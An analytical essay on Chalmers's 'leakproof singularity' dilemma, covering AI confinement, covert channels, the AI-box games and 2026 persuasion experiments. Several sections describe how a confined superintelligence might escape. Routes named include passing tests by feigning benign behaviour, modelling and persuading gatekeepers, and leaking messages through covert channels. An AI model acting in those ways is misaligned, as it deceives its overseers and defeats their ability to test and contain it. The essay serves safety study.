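# The dilemma that a leakproof AI singularity is either impossible or useless

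## The proposal to build superintelligence inside a sealed simulation

A leakproof singularity is a hypothetical way of creating machines far more intelligent than people by developing them inside a simulated world from which nothing could get out. The philosopher David Chalmers introduced the idea at a conference in 2009. In a paper the next year, he concluded that a truly leakproof version is "impossible, or at least pointless", because a simulation that nobody can observe is useless, and observing it lets information out. Both the proposal and the objection draw on older ideas about runaway machine intelligence and about confining computer programs.

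### Good's argument and Chalmers's labels

"Singularity" has several meanings, some very loose. Chalmers uses it for an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one and intelligence rapidly rises far above the human level. The British statistician I. J. Good gave the basic argument for expecting this in his 1965 article *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human being in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself. Its successors could do the same, so people would not need to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine.

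Good made that last claim on the condition that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge included the condition when he quoted Good in *Technological Singularity* (1993), but Chalmers's quotation ends just before it. Sealing the machine in a simulation is, in effect, an attempt to control it without relying on its docility.

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) restated Good's reasoning as premises about three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers argued that there will be AI, that if there is AI, there will soon be AI+, and that if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++. Each step holds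 only "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of will, or active prevention. He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. He thought human-level AI would be surprising within thirty years but more likely than not before 2100.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, which assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose that every generation is more intelligent than its maker by a factor of at least δ. After n generations intelligence has grown by a factor of at least δⁿ, so a hundredfold increase takes at most about log 100 / log δ generations. With δ at 1.1, that is 49 generations. If returns diminish, so that a gain of 10% is followed by gains of 5%, 2.5% and so on, the total gain levels off at about 21% and there is no explosion.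 Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he still finds the thesis plausible. He argues that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance.

Chalmers measures intelligence purely by behaviour, so it makes no difference to his case whether the machine understands anything or is conscious, because a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world either way. He also grants that a self-reinforcing ability, such as skill at programming, need not bring every other ability with it, and he considers it an open question how closely abilities go together. The answer affects any claim about what a confined superintelligence could do to the people watching it, since skill at programming may not bring insight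 into human psychology.

### Constraints on the system and constraints around it

If an intelligence explosion is possible, the practical problem is how to make a good outcome more likely. Chalmers divides the safeguards into internal constraints, on the AI's make-up, and external constraints, on its relations with humans.

One internal constraint is to limit what the system can do, for instance by building it to answer questions without having goals of its own. An AI that acts on the world only by answering questions is usually called an oracle. Chalmers discusses this option only briefly. He doubts that such systems are feasible, and he expects the arrangement to be unstable anyway because somebody will eventually create an autonomous AI, if only by copying a human brain in software. But he allows that limited systems might be a useful first step.

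The other internal constraint is to give the system good values. Programmers who write an AI directly can perhaps write its goals too. If the AI comes from machine learning or simulated evolution, its makers can only reward or select for certain behaviour, and Chalmers thinks evolved systems are not especially likely to defer to another species. Even if the first generation has good values, the last may not. In a crisis, for example, a system might have to build a powerful successor at once, with no time to get the successor's values right. A superintelligence could also endanger humans without being hostile to them. If it cares about scientific progress and is indifferent to human existence, Chalmers sees no reason to expect humans to survive in the long run.

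Chalmers also considers a more hopeful possibility, drawn from Immanuel Kant. If full rationality includes morality, and intelligence goes with rationality, then an intelligence explosion should produce systems that are far more moral as well as far more intelligent. Chalmers leans towards David Hume's opposing view, that a system of any intelligence may have any values, but he is not certain of it.

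Chalmers argues that even if the machine's designers meant it to be benign, we will want to verify that it is before giving it unfettered access to our world. The testing has to happen where a bad result would do little damage. Giving the machine a robot body in our own surroundings is the worst choice, because the robot could compete with us for space and energy and harm us physically. He therefore turns to external constraints.

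### Confinement before Chalmers

Computer scientists had already faced a modest version of the problem. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants the results without letting the program pass the data to the program's owner. He used the term "confinement problem" for the task of preventing a program from passing information outside without authorisation. He pointed out that a leak is worse than a malfunction because wrong results leave the customer with evidence, while a leak usually leaves none.

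Lampson found three kinds of channel through which data might get out. A program can use storage, for example by writing the data into a file that its owner reads later. It can also misuse a legitimate channel, such as the bill for its services, which its owner has to see, by encoding information in the amount charged. Strict rules about the form of bills reduce this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it takes much more drastic measures. The third kind is the covert channel, which was not designed to carry information. The program might alternate between heavy calculation and heavy use of the disk, while a second program on the same machine detects the changes in performance and decodes them as ones and zeros. Lampson observed that, with a suitable code, any effect greater than zero is enough to get the message through.

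Total isolation, which forbids the confined program to call any other program, would stop all of this. Lampson called the rule "quite impractical", since even innocuous requests to the operating system can carry data. His alternative was to let the customer determine everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels, and to have the operating system enforce this by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk operations. A customer who found that too expensive could accept some leakage and limit its rate. Lampson thought a solution was conceivable but doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

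In Lampson's problem, the customer is supposed to receive the results, and only information that reaches a third party counts as a leak. In Chalmers's argument, any information that crosses the confined system's boundary is a leak, even if it is harmless, because the danger from a superintelligence lies partly in what reaches the authorised reader. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy later adapted Lampson's problem to AI, and his definition also allows authorised outputs.

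The second line of thought comes from the literature on the singularity. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and examine and use their results safely. Vinge replied that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". He argued that a person locked at home, with only limited data access to masters outside who think a million times more slowly, would surely find a way out over a period of years. At that ratio, five years for the prisoner are less than three minutes for the masters. Vinge calls a human sort of mind running this fast weak superhumanity. He expected strong superhumanity to differ from us in kind, as we differ from dogs, whose thinking might not add up to one human insight in a thousand years, even if sped up.

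Vinge's argument is only suggestive, because he does not explain how the prisoner gets out. There are at least two ways. The masters may release it, by deciding to give the confined system wider access to the world, or it may escape, by gaining access that nobody authorised. Thinking faster helps with both, but they call for different defences, since better security does not stop the masters from changing their minds. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's "AI-box" experiments, in which one person plays an AI and tries to talk another into letting it out, concern release. Chalmers blurs the distinction by using "leaking" both for information getting out of a simulation and for AI systems getting out when humans let them go.

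### The simulated world

Chalmers proposes creating AI and AI+ in a virtual world. Unlike Vinge's prisoner, they would, as far as possible, not know that there is an outside or that anyone is there, and would have no way to communicate with them. The makers would set the laws of the virtual world so that no action within it leads out. Chalmers calls this rule "no red pills", after the film *The Matrix*, where swallowing a red pill is the way out of a simulated reality. The systems would otherwise be free to act as they like. They could design more intelligent successors, which could design their own, through many cycles and in principle all the way to AI++. Humans would observe from outside how the systems behave in many different environments, and only then decide whether to give them access to our world.

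Chalmers describes two ways to build the simulated world. The first is to simulate something like a whole physical world, with the inhabitants' brains as part of its physics. This would take enormous processing power, and the host computer would limit the speed and capacity of everything in the simulation, including any intelligence explosion. The second is to give the world a simple physics and run the minds as separate processes, much as existing virtual worlds do. This would take far less computation, but inhabitants who investigated their own bodies would find no brains, and Chalmers expects them to conclude, like Descartes, that mind is separate from matter. They would also have no brains to modify, so their makers would have to give them special access to their own code before they could improve themselves.

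Chalmers first presented the scheme at the Singularity Summit in New York on 3 October 2009, when he was more hopeful about it. According to *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation* (Wood 2009), a summary David Wood wrote the day after hearing the talk, Chalmers thought simulated evolution was the most plausible route to AI++ and recommended it as the safest. The talk had four rules: create AI in simulated worlds, no red pills, no external input, and go slow. Wood quotes him as saying, "The key to controllable singularity is preventing information from leaking in." The watchers would see in, but the simulated minds must not be able to discern the watchers' reactions, because they might learn from those reactions how to manipulate the watchers.

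According to Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009), the makers would select the smartest programs and adjust the simulated world to favour those with pro-human traits. In a live report in The New Atlantis, Chalmers dismissed built-in constraints as impractical because the systems are so hard to predict. He preferred to monitor new intelligences as they appear and terminate the undesirable ones, and he considered the ease of doing this another advantage of simulation.

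Announcing the paper in 2010, David Chalmers called it a written version of the talk and himself "still an amateur on these topics". He still advises starting in virtual worlds, but he is no longer confident that they can be sealed. He now calls confining a superintelligence to a virtual world "almost certainly impossible" and recommends the method mainly for the early stages of AI and AI+. He also changes the talk's "no external input" to "minimize input", because humans will have designed the simulated world and its inhabitants will be able to learn something about humans from its design. Instead of termination, he proposes slowing the simulation's clock, because he thinks switching off conscious systems would be a form of genocide. According to Popular Science, he had already raised this worry in the talk.

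Chalmers may have changed his mind less than these contrasts suggest. Three days after the talk, a reader named Darren Reynolds commented on Wood's post that it had been "pretty much Chalmers' point" that a leakproof simulation would be very hard to build and pointless once built. A blog comment is weak evidence, and the objection appears in none of the three reports of the talk. But if Reynolds was right, Chalmers already recognised the difficulty when he gave the talk, and he made it central in the paper.

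## The argument that a leakproof singularity is impossible or pointless

Chalmers (2010) makes the objection in only four sentences. After describing the ideal as a virtual environment "from which nothing can leak out", he says that a moment's reflection is enough to see that it fails. To be useful or interesting to us, an AI system has to affect us in some way, and at a minimum we must be able to observe it. But when we observe a virtual world, some information passes from it into our world and affects us.

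### The four premises

Chalmers does not number these steps, although he does number the steps of his argument that there will be superintelligence. If an argument has explicit premises, Chalmers explains, readers can see exactly what an opponent has to deny and then assess the cost of denying it. The objection can have the same treatment:

1. If an AI system is useful or interesting to us, it has some effect on us.
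2. If it has some effect on us, then at the least we observe it.
3. If we observe it, information moves from its world to ours.
4. If it is leakproof, no information moves from its world to ours.

Therefore, no AI system is both leakproof and useful or interesting to us.

Chalmers doesn't state premise 4, but it follows from his definition if by "nothing" he means that neither AI systems nor information can leak out. He must mean this, because otherwise observing the simulation would not count against the ideal.

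The argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion has to be true if its premises are. Suppose a system is both leakproof and useful. Because it is useful, it affects us, so we observe it, and information moves from its world to ours. But a leakproof system lets no information into our world, so no system is both.

This argument rules out only a system that is both leakproof and useful, so a leakproof but useless system remains possible. To show that a leakproof singularity is impossible, Chalmers would also need to assume that it must be useful, but many things exist without being useful.

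His phrase "impossible, or at least pointless" makes sense if the ideal can mean two things. If the ideal includes monitoring, as it does in his description, then it contradicts itself and nobody could achieve it. If the ideal is only the seal, the argument gives no reason to think that nobody could build one, but the builders would get nothing from it. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy 2015), a survey of proposals for dealing with dangerous AI, puts the point the second way, saying that perfect isolation would prevent us from even observing the system.

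Chalmers seems to accept that simulations can run without anyone watching. In a footnote, he considers whether we live in a simulation whose makers might soon contact us. He thinks it perhaps more likely that ours is one of billions "running unattended in the background".

The four premises have no bearing on whether engineers could build a perfect seal. In a comment on Wood's report of the 2009 talk, a reader writing as gwern gave two practical reasons to doubt that they could. A virtual world capable of growing an AI would need constant data and adjustment from outside, and ordinary programs have often detected that they were running on a simulated machine. If gwern is right, a perfect seal may be impossible in practice too, but this claim about computers would need its own evidence.

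### Value that never reaches us

Premise 1 looks doubtful if a sealed simulation contains conscious beings who live well. Nobody outside would ever learn about them, but their lives would be good for them, and many people would think it good that they exist. Chalmers cannot easily dismiss this, since his objection to switching off conscious systems implies that their lives matter even if they are no use to anyone outside. Earlier in the paper, he also distinguishes subjective value, which is what is good for a particular person and those the person cares about, from objective value, which is what is good from a neutral standpoint. A sealed world might have a lot of objective value.

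The words "to us" limit the premise to what is useful or interesting to people outside, so this case does not refute it. But they also weaken the conclusion, because "pointless" now means only "pointless for us". Someone who wanted to bring happy beings into existence would have a reason to build a sealed world, although she could never check that they were happy rather than miserable. The argument therefore shows only that a leakproof singularity cannot serve any purpose that depends on our finding out what happens inside or receiving something from it. Those purposes include Chalmers's own, which is to test an AI before releasing it, and obtaining the cures and discoveries that people usually hope to get from superintelligence.

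Premise 1 is harder to defend for "interesting" systems than for "useful" ones. Astronomers take an interest in regions of the universe so distant that no light from them will ever reach us. Similarly, people might be interested in a sealed simulation because they know how they set it up and can reason about what is probably going on inside, even though the system has no effect on them. So premise 1 is false in the everyday sense of "interesting", but true if an interesting system is one that teaches us something we could not have worked out without it. Chalmers needs only the second sense for his argument.

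A stranger exception comes from the talk. According to Wood, Chalmers asked what people should do once superintelligence existed inside the simulation, and he defended uploading, which means copying human minds into a computer. Enhanced versions of ourselves would enter the new world. If nothing could ever come back out, that world might still be extremely useful to the people inside. Premise 3 would then be false, because they would observe the world every day without any information leaving it.

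The argument therefore assumes that we stay outside the simulation. Dropping that assumption creates serious problems, because the first people to upload would have to go in without knowing anything about the simulation. They would also bring in a great deal of information about human beings, which Chalmers wants to keep out.

### Effects that nobody observes

Premise 2 is false as it stands, because things can affect us without our observing them. For example, an AI might control the ventilation in an office and improve the air for staff who never observe the AI or know that it exists.

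This does not make the system leakproof, because the ventilation changes according to what the AI does, so the air in the office carries information about the AI whether or not anyone measures it. A sounder version of the argument leaves out observation and replaces premises 2 and 3 with the single claim that if a system's activity affects us, information moves from its world to ours.

The difference has to come from what the system does, not merely from the machine that runs it. A computer running a sealed simulation gives off heat, which could warm a building. If the computer draws the same power whatever happens in the simulation, the heat carries no information about the inhabitants. But then the AI itself is not useful, since an electric heater would do just as well. If the power varies with the inhabitants' activity, a person with a thermometer could learn something about them, much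 as Lampson's second program obtained information about the first from changes in the computer's performance.

The repaired argument fits a precise concept from computer security. Researchers at the institute SRI developed a theory of "noninterference" between security domains, the parts of a system that a security policy keeps separate. One domain is noninterfering with another if no action in the first can influence what the second later sees. If we treat the simulation as one domain and the people outside as the other, the simulation is leakproof when nothing its inhabitants do can affect what we see. We can learn nothing from such a system, however intelligent it is.

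The word "can" matters in this definition, as it does in Chalmers's. Chalmers says that we must be *able* to observe a useful system, but that information leaks when we *do* observe it. The owners of a superintelligence could keep it in a box with a closed shutter, in reserve for an emergency. They might reasonably consider it useful even if the emergency never comes, just as a fire extinguisher is worth having in a house that never burns. As long as the shutter stays closed, no information gets out.

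If "leakproof" means that nothing *does* leak, this box is both leakproof and useful, and the argument fails. If it means that nothing *can* leak, the box is not leakproof, because it has a shutter that opens. Chalmers defines the ideal by what can leak out, so he can answer the objection if he reads the other premises the same way. On that reading, a useful system is one we can observe, information can leave any system we can observe, and information cannot leave a leakproof system.

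### A single figure read after the run

Premise 3 is easy to accept when people watch a simulation on a screen for months, but it is less obvious when they get almost no information from it. Suppose a simulation runs for a year with nobody watching and then stops. A researcher reads only the number of generations that passed before the first AI+ appeared.

The premise holds even here, because the researcher learns something about the simulated world from it when she reads how many generations it took. The number would carry no information only if it had to be the same whatever happened inside, and then she would have had no reason to run the simulation. Even the fact that the run has finished is information if it might have gone on longer.

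Chalmers discusses simulations of roughly this kind in his reply to the paper's commentators. One of them, the philosopher Jesse Prinz, had suggested that if a singularity is likely, it has probably already happened and we are simulated beings. Prinz thought our creators would then be likely to destroy us before we became intelligent enough to threaten them. Chalmers answered that the great majority of simulations will probably be "unobserved". Superintelligent beings might run millions at once and gather statistics at the end for scientific purposes. He thought they might well find ways to prevent leakage, so that these simulations would pose little danger to them. He said the greatest danger comes from observed simulations.

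This does not fit well with the 2010 argument. Gathering statistics from a simulation is a way of observing it, so premise 3 applies to the statistics as much as to a live picture. By the earlier paper's standard, the simulations in Chalmers's reply are therefore not leakproof. If they were, the superintelligent scientists would get no statistics from them and could not do their science.

The two passages are compatible if Chalmers is considering in the reply how dangerous a leak is rather than whether there is one. Reading a few figures at the end reveals much less than watching for a year. Once the run has stopped, the inhabitants also can't see how anyone reacts and try something else, though they might have manipulated the figures if they guessed that somebody would read them. The comparison is still reasonable, but it makes sense only if some leaks are worse than others, and the four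 premises don't distinguish between a single number and a complete recording.

### Whether safety requires a perfect seal

Premise 4 is true by definition, so the only question is whether the definition sets a sensible standard. Chalmers also uses "leak" for information about us getting in, but the argument depends only on information getting out. Requiring that no information gets in either would make a leakproof singularity even harder to achieve, but would not change the reasoning.

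The dilemma arises only under the strict definition that Darren Reynolds gave in his comment on Wood's post, where he wrote that no information ever comes out of a leakproof simulation. The talk, as Wood reported it, emphasized information leaking *in*. A simulation that people watched through a perfect one-way mirror would let no information in and could still be very useful, so premise 4 would be false and there would be no dilemma.

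Safety seems to require less than complete silence. The fear is that a superintelligence will gain power over our world or lead people to do something disastrous. Silence would prevent both, but weaker restrictions might too. Computer-science definitions of confinement, for instance, allow authorised outputs. But Lampson also required a confined program to be memoryless, meaning it keeps nothing from one use to the next, because otherwise it could store a customer's data and hand them over when its owner next ran it.

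Chalmers has a reason to be stricter, since the authorised reader may be the very person a superintelligence is trying to influence. But showing that the superintelligence's answers are dangerous would take a further argument. Premise 4 does not provide one, because it counts every output as a leak, whatever effect the output might have.

### A sealed machine with one lamp

A superintelligent machine could be sealed in a vault whose only link to the outside is a lamp on the door, which the machine can switch on or leave off. Before sealing the vault, the builders would give the machine one question with two possible answers. They would look at the lamp only once, at a time fixed in advance, because if they kept watching, the machine could flash the lamp to send messages in Morse code.

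This machine is not leakproof, because what the builders learn from the lamp depends on what the machine did. If they chose a good question, they also learn something useful, so the conclusion of the four-premise argument is right about this machine. But the machine is still in the vault, with no network connection and no way to move things. Unless the vault has a flaw it can exploit, it will get out only if somebody opens the door, and all it can do to make that happen is light the lamp or leave it dark.

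A leak as small as one lamp can be harmless or disastrous, depending on what the builders have decided to do in response. If they asked which of two routes for a railway tunnel to survey first, the lamp only determines which route they choose, and the vault stays shut. But if they asked whether the machine is safe to release, and have agreed to open the door if the lamp comes on, the machine can get out by lighting the lamp.

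Chalmers's proposal partly resembles the question about release, although the watchers would not ask the simulated AI whether it was safe and would see far more than a lamp. They would study its behaviour to decide whether to let it out, so the information that makes the simulation useful to them would also lead to its release. An AI that suspected this might behave well until the test ended.

A leak of information also doesn't imply that the system will get out or that anyone will be harmed, because these are separate events. The lamp leaks information while the machine stays where it is. A benign system might leave its simulation and harm nobody, and a system that never leaves can still cause harm. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper about AIs that can only answer questions, lists traps, social engineering (manipulating people, for instance into giving up access or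 secrets) and dependence among the dangers to users. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that if people came to rely on a confined AI, they might find it impossible to reset or modify.

### The second argument

Chalmers uses another argument to reach his stronger conclusion that confining a superintelligence is almost certainly impossible. A superintelligence that can communicate with us, or that knows or can infer enough about us, can work out what behaviour would lead us to let it out. So if it wants to get out, it almost certainly will.

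This argument is empirical, while the first is close to a matter of definition and applies to any simulation, however stupid its inhabitants. Even a simulated ant colony is not leakproof if somebody watches the ants, though that leak is no cause for concern. The second argument applies only to systems of extraordinary ability, and it depends on how much such a system could infer about people, how far it could influence them through its output, whether they can release it, and whether it wants to leave. Chalmers could be wrong about any of these, which is presumably why he writes "almost certainly" here but not when he presents the dilemma.

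The word "impossible" therefore has different meanings in the two conclusions. A simulation that is both perfectly sealed and watched is a logical contradiction. If Chalmers is right, confining a superintelligence is impossible in practice, because its captors would be far less capable than it is. Confusing the two meanings makes the second conclusion seem as certain as the first.

Other writers largely agree with the second conclusion. In a 2015 literature review, Sotala and Yampolskiy found an apparent consensus that external constraints might help temporarily with less advanced systems but would be useless against superintelligent ones. That agreement is weak evidence, because these writers had no superintelligence to test and relied on much the same reasoning as Chalmers. Part of that reasoning concerns the system's goals and preferences. Chalmers takes it as a working assumption that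 AI systems have these, and he concedes that this may be anthropomorphism.

The main replies reject different parts of the two arguments. People who value a sealed world for the sake of its inhabitants reject premise 1 if the words "to us" are removed. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) rejects premise 4's perfect seal as a standard for safety. He proposes a protocol that might delay the harm from a singularity while still letting humanity benefit. His restrictions on questions and answers are meant to leave the system too little output to influence anyone. He can therefore accept that every useful system leaks but deny that every leak would let a superintelligence escape.

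Those who propose oracles with nothing to gain from influencing their readers reject the assumption about the system's goals. A system whose goals do not depend on what happens after it answers has no reason to use its answers to get out, however capable it may be. The case for more ordinary oracles is more modest. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes them as "not particularly safe" but "strictly safer than general AIs", which can be true even if their containment is imperfect.

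In response to the second argument, Chalmers proposes keeping information about us out of the simulation, so that the inhabitants have less to work with. Sceptics object that a world cut off in this way may not produce anything worth seeing, which makes the dilemma worse. They can accept all four premises and still deny that being able to watch a simulation is enough to make it useful, since premise 2 only makes observation necessary.

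Chalmers accepts both arguments but thinks the second applies only to AI++. With AI and AI+, he thinks we can reasonably expect at least an initial period in which we can observe the systems without giving them control over our world.

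## How observation could lead to release

Chalmers's case against confining a superintelligence rests on the people outside, not on a flaw in the software. They will presumably build the simulation with some way of opening it. They might connect the system to the internet, give it control of machines in the physical world, or put it in a body. Chalmers thinks many of the benefits of AI+ may lie in this sort of access, so the makers have good reason to keep the ability to grant it. But if they can release the system, it can leave by getting them to do so.

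### From conversation to behaviour

Chalmers begins with an AI+ that knows we exist and can talk to us. It could tell us what it would do in our world, such as curing diseases, ending poverty and saving people who might otherwise die in the coming days and months, and its claims could be true. He says an AI+ could "presumably" do or say many things to persuade humans to give it access.

Chalmers is more confident about AI++. It could reverse engineer human psychology to work out which messages are likely to lead to its release. He concludes that if it is communicating with us and wants to leave, it will do so.

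Refusing to talk to an AI++ would not be enough to contain it, because observation alone could lead to its release. If it had read human texts, it could model much of our psychology and then behave within its own world in a way that would make anyone watching choose to let it out. Keeping information about us out of the simulation would make this harder, but Chalmers thinks an AI++ might still devise a strategy based on the bare possibility that somebody designed its world.

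Chalmers's claims get weaker as the system has less information about us. He says that an AI++ that talks to us *will* get out if it wants to, but that one that knows nothing about us only *might* find a way. His general conclusion is that confinement is almost certainly impossible. His reasoning supports this much better for a system that talks to people or has read what they write than for one that can study only the physics of its own world.

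### When good behaviour proves little

The watchers in Chalmers's scheme want to find out whether a system is benign. Suppose they at first think it is equally likely to be benign or dangerous, and that a benign system always passes their test. If a dangerous system passes only one time in ten, a pass reduces the probability of danger from 50% to about 9%. But if a dangerous system knows what the watchers hope to see and can always produce it, it also passes every time, so information has leaked out of the simulation and the probability of danger is still 50%.

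A longer test helps only if the system cannot keep up the pretence. Chalmers also proposes examining the system's internal processing, which might work better because a system may have less control over its processing than over its behaviour. That advantage would shrink if the makers gave the system access to its own code to improve itself.

### What the argument assumes

The system must have a reason to leave. It need not be hostile to have one, because a system whose real goal was to cure diseases would benefit from access to hospitals and laboratories. Some proposals for safer oracles try to remove any such reason.

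The system also has to be able to model us, and modelling us has to be enough to get it released. The first does not guarantee the second, because an AI++ might predict a gatekeeper's reactions perfectly and find that she would refuse whatever it said. Chalmers assumes that some message or behaviour would get real gatekeepers to release the system, and that the system can produce it through whatever output it has.

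Finally, for observation to lead to release, the gatekeepers must be unable to bind themselves in advance. Yampolskiy recommends never letting an AI out of confinement. People could still use its answers under that rule, but they would give up the release that Chalmers's testing is meant to prepare for. Those with the power to repeal the rule may also face commercial pressure to do so. Gatekeepers could bind themselves more tightly by building no mechanism for release, or by dividing the authority so that nobody can release the AI alone. Chalmers does not discuss such arrangements.

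How much multiple gatekeepers would help depends on who has the power to release the system. If each of ten gatekeepers has a 5% chance of giving in, independently of the others, the chance of a release is about 40% when any one of them can release the system, and about one in ten trillion when all ten must agree. The second figure is far too optimistic for a superintelligence, because an argument that persuades one gatekeeper may well persuade the others.

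### The AI-box experiments

People kept telling Yudkowsky that they would simply refuse to release a confined AI. To show that words could be enough to persuade them, he offered to play the AI in a private online chat lasting at least two hours, with the doubter as gatekeeper. The gatekeeper could decide beforehand to refuse, and Yudkowsky would pay him if he held out. Nathan Russell played for $10 in March 2002 and David McFadzean for $20 that July, and both let Yudkowsky out.

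Yudkowsky later described three more games in *Shut up and do the impossible!* People had begun offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them, and he accepted after checking that they could afford to lose the money. He won the first game and lost the next two, then stopped because he did not like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

In total, the gatekeepers released the AI in three of five games. With so few games, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, even if the gatekeepers had been chosen at random. Yudkowsky instead chose his first two opponents because they could not imagine being persuaded, while the later ones seemed to him merely curious.

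The 2002 games had no agreed rules except secrecy and the minimum time. Yudkowsky wrote a fuller set after the second game to guide future ones, and said he had followed its restrictions on the AI player in both games. Some of the rules handicap the AI. The AI player cannot offer real money, and the gatekeeper has to release the AI deliberately, so a trick does not count. A concession such as limited internet access does not count either, even though a real AI could obviously use it to get loose.

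Other rules help the AI. The gatekeeper has to keep talking, and she must decide alone whether to release the AI, without consulting friends. If she tests a cure the AI has offered or examines its code, the AI player decides what she finds. If she asks for a week to think, the AI player can say that the week has passed and continue the conversation. These rules exclude most precautions that real gatekeepers could take. Yudkowsky suggested variants with committees, and with gatekeepers who have no authority to release the AI, but left them for others to try.

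Nobody outside the games knows how Yudkowsky won, because the players agreed to reveal only the result. He has said only that there was no clever trick and that he "did it the hard way". He wanted this secrecy because he expected sceptics who read a transcript to say that it would not have convinced them. The secrecy also prevents anyone from checking whether the same words would work on a person guarding a real AI. A player with $10 at stake and no dangerous AI to release might give in for reasons that a real guard would not have.

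Yampolskiy called the experiments "unscientific and explicitly designed to show impossibility of confinement". Yudkowsky largely concedes the first charge, describing the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence". The second charge is less damaging because his opponents claimed that nothing could persuade them, and a single genuine counterexample refutes that claim, whatever the motives of the person who produces it. The games therefore give some reason to distrust people who are certain that they would refuse, but they can't show how often trained guards would give in or whether a committee would do better.

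Yudkowsky also has an argument that does not depend on the results. He says that an argument that would persuade you to release the AI may exist even if you cannot think of one. This is a good reply to an overconfident gatekeeper, but it does not show that such an argument exists, and Chalmers needs there to be one.

### The 2026 experiments on persuasion

There is now much better evidence about machine persuasion, although it concerns an easier task. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four preregistered experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations.

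Three of the experiments measured attitudes. Each participant rated a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured every effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

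The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also picked the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 online workers and hired canvassers from a British fundraising firm who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

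| Human persuaders | Number | Increase in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. In the table, the AI's lead over them comes from a single experiment, while the other leads pool several. When each experiment is measured separately, the AI's lead over debaters was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after, but the debaters' own improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Among participants who had opposed the position they discussed, 48% supported it after talking to an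 AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence.

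These results don't directly support the assumption that a system would succeed by modelling us. Elite debaters took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. They attribute most of the AI's advantage to the amount of information it can supply, whereas Chalmers has in mind insight into human psychology.

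Research on tailoring messages to individuals is inconclusive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which messages fitted to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive and another that found only small effects. A superintelligence might gain much more from understanding its audience than current systems do, or there might be little more to gain. But the speed result suggests that the size of the output channel matters, at least for current systems. Yampolskiy's proposal to allow only one-bit answers would shrink that channel much further.

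### From willing strangers to trained gatekeepers

The experts in these experiments were the persuaders. The people they tried to persuade were paid volunteers whom nobody had trained or asked to resist. The volunteers had nothing to lose by changing their minds about a policy, and at most £1 to lose in the donation experiment. A gatekeeper would know that she was dealing with an AI that might be dangerous, would have instructions to keep it confined, and would probably have colleagues to consult. The experiments therefore don't measure how likely she would be to open the box.

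Knowing that an AI is more persuasive than humans doesn't give us that estimate either. If a champion debater had almost no chance of talking a guard into opening a vault, a somewhat better AI might also have almost none. Shifting average agreement by about 13 points out of 100 is impressive for a short conversation, but release is a single decision that a gatekeeper may have promised never to make.

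Even so, the results make it harder to argue that a text channel is safe because machines are poor persuaders. They also cast doubt on whether a gatekeeper could rely on sensing dishonesty. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had lied. Training might improve detection, but the experiments did not test this. They also did not test whether an AI with bad objectives could influence the people who audit it, a danger that Hackenburg and colleagues mention.

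A compulsory delay between a decision to release and the release itself might give persuasion time to wear off. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. However, nobody knows how much would wear off in a week, and the delay would do little good if the gatekeepers kept talking to the system in the meantime. The researchers leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects, and people who used a confined AI for their work might talk to it every day.

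Chalmers makes the more unusual claim that a system could win its release just by behaving in a certain way where we can see it. Neither the AI-box games nor the persuasion experiments tested anything like this, because both relied on conversation.

### The argument from computability

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) reaches a similar-sounding conclusion without relying on human weakness. It argues that total containment is impossible because of limits on what any computer can calculate. It also mentions Yudkowsky's games as showing that an AI that only answers questions could manipulate people. The games are anecdotal evidence and cannot show this, but the paper's proof does not use them.

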